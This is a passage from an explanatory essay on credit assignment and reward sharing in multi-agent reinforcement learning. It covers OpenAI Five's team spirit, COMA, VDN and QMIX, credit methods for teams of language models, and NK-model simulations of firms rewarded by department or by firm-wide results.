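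| Weight on G | A's preferred format | B's preferred format | Equilibria | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | always 1 | always 0 | (1,0) | 6 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | the same as B's | always 0 | (0,0) | 10 |
| Above 0.4 | the same as B's | the same as A's | (0,0) and (1,1) | 10 or 9 |

With a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, B's reward is still misaligned because B prefers format 0 when A uses format 1, even though the firm would gain if B also used format 1. This misalignment helps the firm by removing the inferior equilibrium at (1,1), so the units do better than the team reward can guarantee.

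Raising the weight slowly has the same benefit. The units start at (1,0), A switches to format 0 once the weight passes 0.2, and (0,0) then stays stable as the weight rises to 1, the full team reward. If the weight instead jumps from 0 to 1, either unit would gain by switching, and the firm ends up with 10 or 9 depending on which moves first.

But the slow route can also lead to a worse outcome. Suppose matching on format 1 brought in 8 instead of 5, so that (1,1) earned 12. B's threshold would fall to 0.25, but A would still switch first, at 0.2. The firm would settle at (0,0), which earns 10, and stay there even after both units were receiving G.

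Adding a local reward to the team reward speeds up learning where the local reward agrees with G, but can slow it down where it doesn't. In the enlarged firm with 98 extra units, suppose B uses format 0 and the weight is 0.3. A's own earnings are higher with format 1 and G is higher with format 0, so the two parts of the blend nearly cancel. A's learnability is 0.34, compared with 0.81 with the team reward, and A needs about 70 trials of each format instead of 13. If B uses format 1, both parts are higher with format 1, and the blend is more learnable than the team reward (1.68 compared with 1.21).

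In 1999, Wolpert and Tumer recommended putting increasing weight on factoredness as the agents approach a Nash equilibrium, so that the group does not settle at the wrong local maximum. Their advice suits the earlier example of an agent with 100 moves, whose reward is an excellent guide until it leads the agent to the last move, which is disastrous.

### OpenAI Five's team spirit

OpenAI used a schedule of this kind to train OpenAI Five, which in April 2019 became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game. The game, Dota 2, is a contest between two teams of five heroes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how each hero earned a raw reward ρ for things like collecting gold and staying healthy. A setting called team spirit, τ, then mixed this with the team's average raw reward:

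reward = (1 − τ) × ρ + τ × average ρ

At 0 each hero receives only its own raw reward, and at 1 all five receive the same amount. The table shows the effect on one hero. The last column gives the noise from the four teammates relative to the weight on the hero's own raw reward, assuming all raw rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

| Team spirit | Weight on own raw reward | Weight on each teammate's | Relative noise from teammates |
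|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 |

If teammates were the only source of noise, a hero would need about 160 times as many trials at a team spirit of 1 as at 0.3 to detect the same change in its own raw reward. Berner and colleagues said they started low because of noise. Lower team spirit reduced gradient variance early in training, so heroes got a clearer signal about their individual fighting skills. Berner and colleagues still considered 1 the right final setting, because they wanted the heroes to act for the whole team.

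In the original ten-month run, team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1. A second run, called Rerun, started at 0.3 and began moving to 0.8 after 13 days. The plan was to continue to 1, but Rerun matched the original system's skill before reaching it. At 0.8, a hero's own raw reward still counts more than twice as much as a teammate's, so matching the original system's skill did not require a fully shared reward.

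Berner and colleagues also ran short tests with team spirit fixed at different values. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. A team spirit of 0 gave the fastest learning below a skill of 125, and 0.5 was best at 150 and 175. This fits Wolpert and Tumer's advice, but the tests covered only early training. Berner and colleagues expected a team spirit of 1 to be best later in training but did not test this. The full runs also changed other settings, so they do not isolate the effect of team spirit.

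They also briefly tried picking one of four team spirit values at random for each game and telling the heroes which one applied. They hoped this would encourage more varied play, but decided it was not helping.

Even with a team spirit of 0, the reward was not purely local, because every hero received 5 points for a win, along with other team rewards such as those for destroying buildings. With a team spirit of 1, the reward was still not equivalent to winning. The researchers once found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unchanged version to about 55 percent but left the reward about the same. Training had not found this improvement, probably because it barely changed the reward. Rewarding only wins and losses would have been better aligned, but in a small test it made learning much slower.

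### Other schedules and mixtures

The same schedule can fail in other tasks. *Megaverse* (2021) copied it for teams of two and four agents in simulated environments, raising team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. In every task except one, it made no difference or lowered performance, which the paper attributes to harder credit assignment. The exception was building a tower, where agents with individual rewards competed with each other, and team spirit improved the performance of both team sizes. Sharing rewards adds noise, so it helps only when individual rewards make agents get in each other's way.

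Individual rewards also worked better than a shared reward in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026). When the researchers varied the density of tasks, the drones learned successful policies with either kind of reward, but they learned faster and more steadily with individual rewards. On large grids, training with the shared reward failed altogether.

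Agents can also become willing to cooperate abruptly as the shared part of their reward grows. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes how to find this point. Agents first train on their own rewards and usually reach a poor collective result. The method then raises the share of reward that agents pass to one another until the selfish policies turn cooperative. The game's self-interest level is the largest fraction of their reward that agents can keep while still cooperating. In the firm, the change comes when the weight on G reaches 0.2, so a designer who stopped at 0.19 would gain nothing.

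A schedule can also respond to what happens during training. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) presents a method that adjusts the balance between individual and collective objectives when they pull the policy in different directions, and proves that neither objective gets worse under its assumptions. This guarantee is attractive if fairness to each agent matters in itself, but it can be too strict if only G matters. For example, A's own earnings have to drop from 3 to 2 for the firm to get from 6 to 10.

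Sharing rewards within teams may even produce an unplanned schedule. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) explains that the shared signal grows stronger as teammates learn to obtain more reward, so under certain conditions the team works like a curriculum that gets harder as the learner improves.

Whether an extra reward term helps also depends on the learning method. In *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), charging stations received a bonus for spreading cars evenly across the network. The bonus gave stations that learned independently information they otherwise lacked. But removing it improved the results of QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates during training. QMIX already had information about the load on the whole network, and the bonus pushed it towards a slightly different goal.

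Some designers of language-model teams now skip the local phase. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), every agent trains on one collective signal with no individual credit, and the agents learn their own roles and hierarchy. In *s³* (2026), eight teams attempt the same problem. All members of a team receive the same signal, which is the team's reward minus the average of the eight teams' rewards, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. This adjusts for differences in difficulty between problems, but an unhelpful member of a successful team still gets credit.

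*Avalon-M1* also cites earlier experiments on the video game StarCraft, in which agents that shared one network and learned only from the team reward performed as well as methods with more elaborate credit assignment. Sharing a network may compensate for some of the noise, because every agent's experience trains the same policy.

### Lasting harm from local objectives

A local reward does the most damage when it leaves an agent with no reason to do something the others depend on. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) gives a clear example from a cooking game. In one kitchen, only one chef can supply the ingredients that the other needs. The researchers kept the intermediate rewards and their total unchanged, and varied only who received them. When the chefs shared the credit, they learned to cooperate. When all of it went to the chef who performed the rewarded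 action, the final score fell to 0.4. (In a longer run, the best shared reward reached 168.)

With one of the rewards tested, the supplier put out only 2.1 usable ingredients per episode, down from 13.8. A faster learner would not solve this, since the supplier had nothing to gain from supplying. A schedule that began with this local reward would also give the other chef few chances to practise cooking.

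In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied local objectives in more capable agents. They gave users who shared a resource either one language-model agent each or a single coordinator for all of them. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget of computing tokens too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get their code merged before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best achievable. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to give up a slot got a new one.

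| Environment | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One coordinator | Separate agents with the best instructions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30 / 12 | 64 / 32 | better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Code merging | 81 / 78 | 92 / 93 | 97 / 97 |
| Clinic | 70.5 / 65.3 | 84.3 / 74.2 | 95.3 / 91.8 |

These agents followed written instructions and did not train on the rewards, so slow learning cannot explain the gap. But the objective is not the only difference, because a coordinator also has every request in one place and does not have to negotiate. In the token environment, part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as groups grew from 4 to 16.

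The last column suggests that giving each user a separate agent need not be harmful. In the code-merging test, separate agents merged only 19 to 49 percent of pairs of changes in order of value, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the coordinator. The best results came after Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's priorities. In the token environment, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Both changes bring G into the agents' decisions while each user keeps a separate agent. In the clinic, the instructions were mostly about procedure, such as booking the patient before ending the call.

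A fourth environment, in which personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, shows how poor communication can look like selfishness. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In 94 to 99 percent of completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the task, but that agent had the message in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time.

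Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request survived in 73 percent of the reruns with Opus 5 and 62 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 percent in reruns without the rule. The rule did not change any agent's objective.

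## Can agents infer their own contribution from a shared reward?

Agents can infer their own contribution if the learning algorithm uses information or assumptions beyond G itself. The designer gives every agent G, and the algorithm estimates each agent's part. Bagnell and Ng's lower bound limits any method that uses only G, so some practical methods also assume that the other agents' influence follows a simple pattern, some record what the other agents did, and some restrict how the agents' contributions can combine. These additions largely determine whether a method's estimates are factored, learnable or both.

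### Filtering out the other agents

Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, in *All learning is local* (2003), treated everyone else as background noise. They compared an agent that receives only G to a student in a large class who hears how the whole class did, but has no personal coach. In their model, the reward an agent sees at time t is

G_t = r(i) + b_t

Here r(i) is what the agent earns in its current state i, and b_t is everything the other agents contribute. The agent knows neither, but the model assumes that b_t changes by a small random amount at each step, so a sudden jump in G probably comes from the agent's own move. If G is 230 on one square and 251 on the next, the agent attributes most of the extra 21 to the new square. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, makes this calculation for all states at once. The agent then learns from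 its estimate of r(i) instead of from G.

In a simulated five-by-five grid, an agent could earn at most 20 per step. Chang and colleagues added drifting noise that pushed the reward signal as high as 250. The filtering agent still found the best policy, while an ordinary reinforcement learner did not. The filter's estimates were all about 4 too low, which did no harm because the error was the same for every state.

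They then gave each of ten agents the sum of all ten agents' rewards. Seven of the filtering agents found the best policy and three settled on a slightly worse one. About half of the ordinary learners found the best policy early but later lost it. As the slower agents improved, G rose regardless of what the faster ones did, and the faster ones unlearned their good behaviour.

The filter improves learnability only when the noise drifts. In the enlarged firm, the 98 extra units choose afresh in every trial, so the noise in one trial doesn't help predict the noise in the next, and the filter can do no better than plain averaging. Coupling is a more basic problem, because a filter that stores one value for each of A's formats ranks them in a fixed order, and no fixed order is factored in the firm.

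A filter can still help when its model is wrong. In another test, eight mobile radio nodes had to position themselves to relay data across a small grid, so the best place for one node depended on where the others were. Over ten runs, the network performed better when the nodes used the filter than when they were ordinary learners.

### A critic that sees every agent

Agents that will act separately can often train together in a simulator, where the algorithm sees the whole situation and every agent's move. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used this extra information in a method called COMA. A neural network called the critic learns to predict Q(s, a, b), the total future reward when one agent makes move a and the others make moves b in situation s. The agent's credit is

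credit = Q(s, a, b) − Σ f(a′) × Q(s, a′, b)

where f(a′) is the probability that the agent makes move a′. This is the Aristocrat Utility, with the critic's predictions in place of G. If the critic has learned the firm's four totals and A chooses at random, A's credits equal the Aristocrat Utility values calculated earlier, and nobody has to replay anything to get them.

The subtracted term changes as the agent learns, which was one reason why Wolpert and Tumer used approximations. Foerster and colleagues showed that this does no harm in a policy-gradient method. Write h for the subtracted term and ∇ for the effect of adjusting the agent's parameters. The average effect of h on the learning step is proportional to

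Σ f(a) × ∇log f(a) × h = h × ∇Σ f(a) = h × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting h can therefore reduce noise without changing the average direction of learning.

The critic also has to be small enough to train. COMA's critic takes the other agents' moves as inputs and outputs one value for each move available to the agent being evaluated. With five agents and ten moves each, it needs 10 outputs instead of one for each of the 100,000 joint moves.

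Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where they could not recreate a situation exactly and replay it. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. All agents received the same reward, based on damage dealt and taken, kills and victory. The table gives average win rates in percent. The hand-written rule sends every unit forward to attack one enemy at a time.

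| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons and 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critics (better of two versions) | 56 | 63 | 57 | 27 |
| Central critic with an ordinary baseline | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

The central critic added 8 to 27 points, and replacing its ordinary baseline with the counterfactual one added another 4 to 10. In three of the four battles, most of the improvement came from giving the critic full information rather than from isolating each agent's contribution. With mixed units, COMA did worse than the hand-written rule.

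If the critic is accurate, COMA's credit is factored and has little noise from the other agents, even under strong coupling. But the critic must learn from G, so the difficulty of learning from a shared reward moves to the critic. Errors in the critic's value for the chosen move can mislead the agent, though the subtracted term cannot. Foerster and colleagues expected central critics to be harder to train with many agents. Moghaddasi's wildfire tests showed that a learned estimate of credit can be no better than the team reward.

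### Splitting the team's value

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) started from a different problem, which they called the lazy agent. In a two-player football team that learns from goals alone, the weaker player's shots lower the team's results, so that player may learn to stop shooting and never improve. Their method, VDN, gives each agent a network that estimates the value of its moves from its own observations. During training, the algorithm adds these values, compares the sum with the team's reward and corrects all the networks together. Afterwards, each agent picks the move with the highest estimated value. In two-player maze games, VDN worked much better than one central learner or two independent ones.

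Each agent's value depends only on its own observations and move, which makes it easy to learn from, but VDN assumes that the team's value is the sum of these individual values. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed this assumption by using another network to combine the values. The network can use any function that never falls when an individual value rises, and the function can change with the overall situation. QMIX can therefore exactly represent the earlier production line, where the stages' yields multiply, while VDN can only approximate it.

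Rashid and colleagues showed the difference with a small game. One agent first chooses which of two rounds the team will play. In the safe round the team always earns 7. In the risky round it earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of the two agents' values fits all four payoffs, so VDN estimated the best result of the risky round at 6.51 and chose the safe round. QMIX learned the payoffs correctly and earned 8.

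In StarCraft battles, QMIX did best overall. VDN matched it with eight identical marines, but in the two largest battles with mixed units, VDN did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy. QMIX's agents learned to keep their long-range units behind the others, out of the enemy's reach.

A later paper on the method, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), notes that when the other agents' moves are fixed, the learned team value ranks an agent's moves in the same order as the agent's own network. This is close to factoredness, but with the learned team value in place of G, so the guarantee helps little if the learned value cannot match G.

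This can happen in the original firm. Suppose the units try all four joint moves equally often, and each method finds the fit with the least squared error that its restriction allows.

| A's format, B's format | G | Best fit with a sum (VDN) | Best fit with QMIX's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 10 | 7.5 | 8.33 |
| (1,1) | 9 | 6.5 | 8.33 |
| (1,0) | 6 | 8.5 | 8.33 |
| (0,1) | 3 | 5.5 | 3 |

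VDN overestimates (1,0) and chooses it. QMIX fits the totals better but cannot distinguish between the first three joint moves. To represent the poor result at (0,1), it must assign a higher value to format 1 for A and to format 0 for B, so the units also choose (1,0). Both methods earn the firm 6, the same as with local rewards, even though both learned from G.

Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot fully represent a problem in which an agent's best move depends on what the others do at the same moment. Its individual values have the same limit as any reward based on an agent's own move alone. The limit disappears if A can see B's format before choosing, because A's value can then depend on that format.

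### Measuring the two properties in learned values

Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied Agogino and Tumer's two measures to methods of this kind. They judged QMIX fully factored but said its design does not address learnability. VDN has infinite learnability in theory, but only if the team's value is a sum of individual values. They said COMA aims for both but needs a central critic that is hard to train for large teams. Their verdict on QMIX applies to the team value it learns. In the firm, QMIX's individual values are not factored with respect to G.

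Their own method, DISSC, tries to improve learnability directly. Each agent describes its situation with a list of learned features and predicts how much of each will occur in future. A weighted sum of these predictions estimates the team's value. The agent also learns a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, measuring how much that feature reflects its own contribution. DISSC subtracts the part of this value not attributed to the agent from the central critic's estimate, and adjusts the numbers to make what remains more learnable.

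This resembles a difference reward, but it isn't guaranteed to be factored, because the subtracted term comes from the agent's own observations, which its moves can change. Kim and colleagues measured both properties during training and found that learnability rose while factoredness fell slightly.

The experiments compared DISSC with six other methods, including COMA, QMIX and QTRAN, on five StarCraft battles with five runs each. Nearly every method did well in the two easy battles, though DISSC started more slowly in one of them. In a battle of 2 powerful units against 64 weak ones, only DISSC, QMIX and a variant of QMIX won a meaningful share of games, and DISSC learned fastest. DISSC was the only method that succeeded in the two battles with the most learning agents, 10 and 27.

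This fits the idea that learnability matters more in large groups, but it is not a clean test because DISSC also had a simpler central critic and a different training algorithm from several of its rivals. A separate capture-the-flag game gives more direct evidence, since training became less stable without the learned numbers. But removing the central critic reduced the final result most, much as in the COMA experiments.

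When some information about separate results is available, an algorithm can use it and still maximize the total reward. *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2021) does this by dividing the agents into groups and learning from each group's own reward. For a simple version of the problem, its bound on lost reward grows with the square root of the number of combinations of moves, added up across groups. Ten agents with three moves each have 59,049 combinations as a single group, 45 as five pairs and 30 when each agent stands alone. Smaller groups learn faster, but fewer problems satisfy the method's assumptions, so the designer again trades some ability to represent coupling between agents for speed.

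These methods are still in use. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tests VDN, QMIX and QTRAN alongside MAPPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches VDN and QMIX with the same warning about what a sum cannot represent. *QSIM* (2026) adds a correction for overestimated values, which matched or improved the results of VDN, QMIX and a related method, QPLEX, in every environment tested.

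Coupling is still the main weakness of these methods. *QTRAN* (2019) introduced a less restrictive way to split the team's value, which handled a coupled game that VDN and QMIX could not. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) found that QTRAN did poorly in more complex StarCraft and football tasks, while QMIX and QPLEX had difficulty finding the best solutions. The paper proposes dropping QMIX's restriction. In two small coupled games, the unrestricted version learned the correct payoffs and QMIX did not. Without the restriction, individual and joint choices may disagree during training, so the method relies on suitable exploration to make them agree.

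### Crediting language models that work together

A language model's move can be a long text, so an algorithm cannot average over all the alternative moves as COMA does. The simplest solution is to give every model in a team the same reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys other methods, including two that use a language model to assign credit. In one, the model reads the whole conversation and judges each agent's contribution. In the other, it writes a program that calculates the credit. Both replace a mathematical definition of contribution with a model's judgement, so neither guarantees that the reward is factored.

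*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tests a more exact method on pairs of models. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, uses it to answer a mathematics problem. With the shared reward, both are rewarded for a correct answer. With counterfactual credit, the Thinker's reward is the pair's result minus the Solver's result when it works alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward instead combines the pair's result with its own result when it works alone.

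The table gives the percentage of 500 test problems that each pair solved. GRPO and GSPO are training algorithms that compare several attempts at the same problem.

| Training algorithm | Models | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| GRPO | Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 |
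| GSPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| GSPO | OLMo3 7B | 87.0 | 84.4 |
| GSPO | OLMo3 7B with Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87.2 | 87.0 |

The gains are between 5 and 11 extra answers out of 500, and the largest loss is 13 answers. On a smaller test, where each answer counts for 2.5 points, the results with GRPO ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. Counterfactual credit also used more computation, and ordinary training with the same amount might have produced some of the gains. We should expect a small benefit with two agents, since each has only one teammate to add noise, and this fits Ben-Gal and Tong's results for small teams.

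Another option is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint result. It is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could join the team. Suppose an absent unit in the original firm earns nothing. At (0,0), A adds 2 if it joins first and 7 if it joins after B, so its Shapley value is 4.5. B's is 5.5. These values add up to the firm's total of 10, whereas their ordinary marginal contributions, 7 and 8, add up to 15.

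*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values for teams of language models, partly because they divide the reward without inflating anyone's credit and discourage competition within the team. But dividing G exactly does not guarantee that each agent's reward is factored. In the firm, the Shapley value gives each unit its own earnings plus half the gain from matching. If that gain were 1.5 instead of 5 and B used format 0, the firm would earn 6.5 with A on format 0 and 6 with A on format 1. A would receive 2.75 with format 0 and 3 with format 1, so it would choose format 1, even though the firm would earn less.

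Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added agent. A team of three has 8 possible groups, counting the empty one, and a team of ten has 1,024. *CASI* (2026) uses Shapley values on a smaller scale, to divide credit among a language model's search queries. It adds the result to the shared reward as adjustments that sum to zero, so some queries gain credit only as others lose it.

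*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls its method, SHARP, Shapley-based, but SHARP avoids most of this computation by removing only one agent at a time. The same language model acts as a planner, which divides a question into tasks, and as workers, which search the web or run code. A worker's credit is 1 if hiding its output turns a right final answer wrong, −1 if hiding it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 if hiding it makes no difference. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero.

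Besides these credits, every agent receives the shared result, with equal weight, and a local reward for making valid tool calls. The local reward is not factored, since a valid search can be useless, but it has only a ninth of the shared result's weight.

On 200 questions that require several steps of reasoning, accuracy was 47.0 percent without the contribution credits, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only, and 50.8 with both. Using both credits gave only seven or eight more correct answers than using neither, so the benefit of combining them is uncertain. Across four sets of questions, SHARP averaged 32.6 percent, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method, which used a shared reward.

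Removing one agent at a time misses contributions that overlap. If two workers find the same crucial fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, whereas the Shapley value would give each half. Even after training with SHARP, about 83 percent of worker calls neither helped nor harmed the answer by this measure. Some were probably useless, but others may have duplicated useful work.

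Any mistakes in G also carry over into the credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* illustrates a harmful worker with a question about the party of Virginia's governor in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. When that report was hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", a party that formed later. The scoring favoured this answer, so the worker received negative credit for its correct report.

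Calculating credit for every worker roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100, which would offset some of the extra training computation. However, both methods were compared after the same number of training steps, so it is unclear what the shared reward would have achieved with twice the training time.

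## Do locally rewarded departments search faster but less coherently?

Wolpert and Tumer compared a group of learning agents to a company. G is the company's bottom line, the agents are its employees, and each private reward is an employee's performance-based pay. They give stock options as an example of factored pay, but say that options usually work better in small companies than in large ones, because employees of a large company have a hard time seeing how their own work affects the stock price.

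They give no data for this remark, and stock options don't quite meet their definition. When the stock price is below the price at which the holder may buy, an option pays nothing, so an employee can improve the company's value without any change in pay.

If the comparison carries over to departments, a head rewarded for the department's results should improve it quickly but make choices that fit badly with the rest of the firm, while a head rewarded for the whole firm's results should find choices that fit, but slowly. Management researchers have simulated both kinds of firm, mostly with the NK model.

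### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the NK model to study how genes interact, and Daniel Levinthal adapted it to firms in 1997. A firm makes N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to raise the advertising budget or widen the product range. Each decision contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the firm's performance, which is G here, is the average of these contributions. In *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), each contribution depends on that decision and K others. *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (2026) gives the example of switching to electric engines, which can help or hurt a firm depending on its other choices.

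The computer draws the contributions at random. If K is 0, each decision needs only two numbers, one for yes and one for no. With eight decisions that all affect one another, each needs 256, one for every combination of choices. Researchers call the resulting table of firm values a landscape, and they run each simulated firm on many landscapes so that the results don't depend on one lucky draw.

The smallest case with any interaction has two decisions that affect each other (N = 2, K = 1). Suppose department A makes one and department B the other.

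| A's choice, B's choice | A's contribution | B's contribution | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| (1,0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| (1,1) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| (0,1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

At (0,0), A can raise its own contribution from 0.5 to 0.8 by switching, but this cuts B's from 0.7 to 0.2 and lowers G from 0.60 to 0.50. With departmental incentives, A switches anyway, and the harm to B leads B to improve its own contribution by switching too. This brings the firm to its best position, (1,1), where G is 0.75 and neither department wants to move. With firm-wide incentives, neither head would leave (0,0), because either switch alone lowers G.

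Exchanging A's contributions at (1,1) and (0,1) would be enough to change this outcome. At every position, one of the departments would want to switch, so the firm would cycle through all four positions forever. Its average G would be 0.55, lower than at the start.

Interactions within a department make its problem harder, but only interactions across departments can put its interests at odds with the firm's. A single K counts both kinds together. *Conformity* (2025) separates them with a variant in which each task depends on K tasks in its own unit and C tasks in each of S other units. With K = 3, C = 1 and S = 4, for example, four of a task's seven links are with other units.

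### Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulated firms

In *Balancing Search and Stability*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2003) varied whether managers were rewarded for the performance of their department or the whole firm. They also varied whether a superior reviewed the managers' proposals, how the firm divided its decisions into departments, which decisions interacted, and how much information managers could process. They concluded that a firm must search broadly for a good set of decisions and then hold on to it, so design choices that widen the search usually make those that add stability more valuable. In *Speed and Search*, Siggelkow and Rivkin (2005) also varied how turbulent the environment was. Firms in turbulent environments had to improve quickly, while firms with many interacting decisions had to search broadly.

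Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, show the mechanics most clearly. Their firms make eight decisions and usually have two departments with four decisions each. In every period, each department head considers between one and four alternatives, which differ from the department's current choices in a single decision. The head calculates the average contribution of the department's own four decisions under each alternative. What happens next depends on the firm's structure:

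- In a decentralized firm, each head adopts the alternative that is best for the department, or keeps the current choices if nothing beats them.
- In a hierarchical firm, each head sends two preferred options to a CEO. The CEO evaluates every combination of these options and the current choices, and adopts the one with the highest G.
- In an integrated firm, one department makes all eight decisions and judges alternatives by G.

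Each firm searched for 200 periods, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 landscapes. The heads of separate departments always had departmental incentives, so the 2006 study compares structures rather than pay. The contrast of interest is that an integrated firm judges changes by G and a decentralized firm judges them by department, but a decentralized firm also has two managers searching instead of one.

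### Departmental incentives and speed

When no decisions interacted, the decentralized firm improved faster at first, which Rivkin and Siggelkow attribute to its two departments examining alternatives in parallel. The integrated firm improved faster at first when every decision affected every other.

The first period is simple enough to calculate, and the calculation separates the effect of incentives from the effect of having a second manager. Suppose each manager considers one alternative and the firm starts from a random set of choices, for which G averages 0.5. The table gives the average gain in G in that period.

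| Who decides | No interactions | Every decision affects every other |
|---|---|---|
| One manager for all eight decisions | 0.021 | 0.058 |
| Two heads with departmental incentives | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Two heads with firm-wide incentives | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| A CEO choosing from two heads' proposals | 0.042 | 0.105 |

The first two rows reproduce both early differences that Rivkin and Siggelkow found, and the third row shows the role of incentives in them. Without interactions, a change that raises a department's average also raises G, so department heads make the same choices under either incentive. The decentralized firm is twice as fast because it has two searchers, and it would be just as fast if both were paid on the firm's result.

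With full interactions, a head who picks the better of two options raises the department's average by about 0.08. But half the time the other head makes a change in the same period, which replaces all of the first department's contributions with new random numbers and erases the gain, so on average about 0.04 remains. Heads with firm-wide incentives reject changes that would lower the other department's results by more than they raise their own, and their gain is about 40 percent larger. Departmental incentives are not faster in either column.

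Other research has reached similar conclusions. *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics* (Blanco-Fernández, 2026) reviews this research and reports that firm-wide incentives generally speed up improvement, citing Siggelkow and Rivkin's papers from 2002 and 2005. The reason given is that department heads with firm-wide incentives stop blocking changes that help the firm but hurt their own departments. Blanco-Fernández adds that the benefit depends on how the departments interact, and that departmental incentives can keep a firm from getting stuck with an inferior set of choices.

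In these simulations, departments rewarded for their own results keep changing things for longer. The simulations do not support calling this search "fast" if that means the firm improves quickly.

### Restlessness and final performance

Rivkin and Siggelkow define a sticking point as a set of choices that a firm will never leave. An integrated firm is stuck when no single change would help the firm as a whole, while a decentralized firm is stuck when neither department head can find a single change that helps their own department.

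With full interactions, each of the 256 sets of choices has eight neighbours that differ in one decision, and all nine sets have independent random values. The chance that a given set is the best of its nine is 1/9, so the expected number of sticking points in an integrated firm is about 28. In a decentralized firm, each head compares the current choices with four alternatives, so the chance that neither wants to move is 1/5 × 1/5, and the expected number is about 10. The decentralized firm's sticking points are also slightly better on average, with a G of about 0.67 compared with 0.65. Heads with firm-wide incentives would have the same 28 sticking points as the integrated firm, since they also stop only where no single change raises G.

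This helps explain Rivkin and Siggelkow's long-run result. With full interactions, the decentralized firm started more slowly than the integrated firm but ended up ahead on average. Its departments kept upsetting each other's plans, which moved the firm off mediocre positions where the integrated firm would have stayed. The same conflicts sometimes kept it from ever settling. It could also get stuck when a change would have helped the firm but hurt the department that had to make it.

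A third firm, which ran as two departments for 50 periods and then as one, did better than either. This let it search broadly at first and then stop accepting changes that lowered G. Like OpenAI Five's schedule, this is a move from local rewards to G. But the early local phase helps here because it is misaligned and pushes the firm out of inferior stable positions, not because it reduces noise.

Rivkin and Siggelkow found that this advantage disappeared when decisions did not interact. It reversed when the firm started only a few changes away from the best set of choices, because the early phase then led the firm away from that set.

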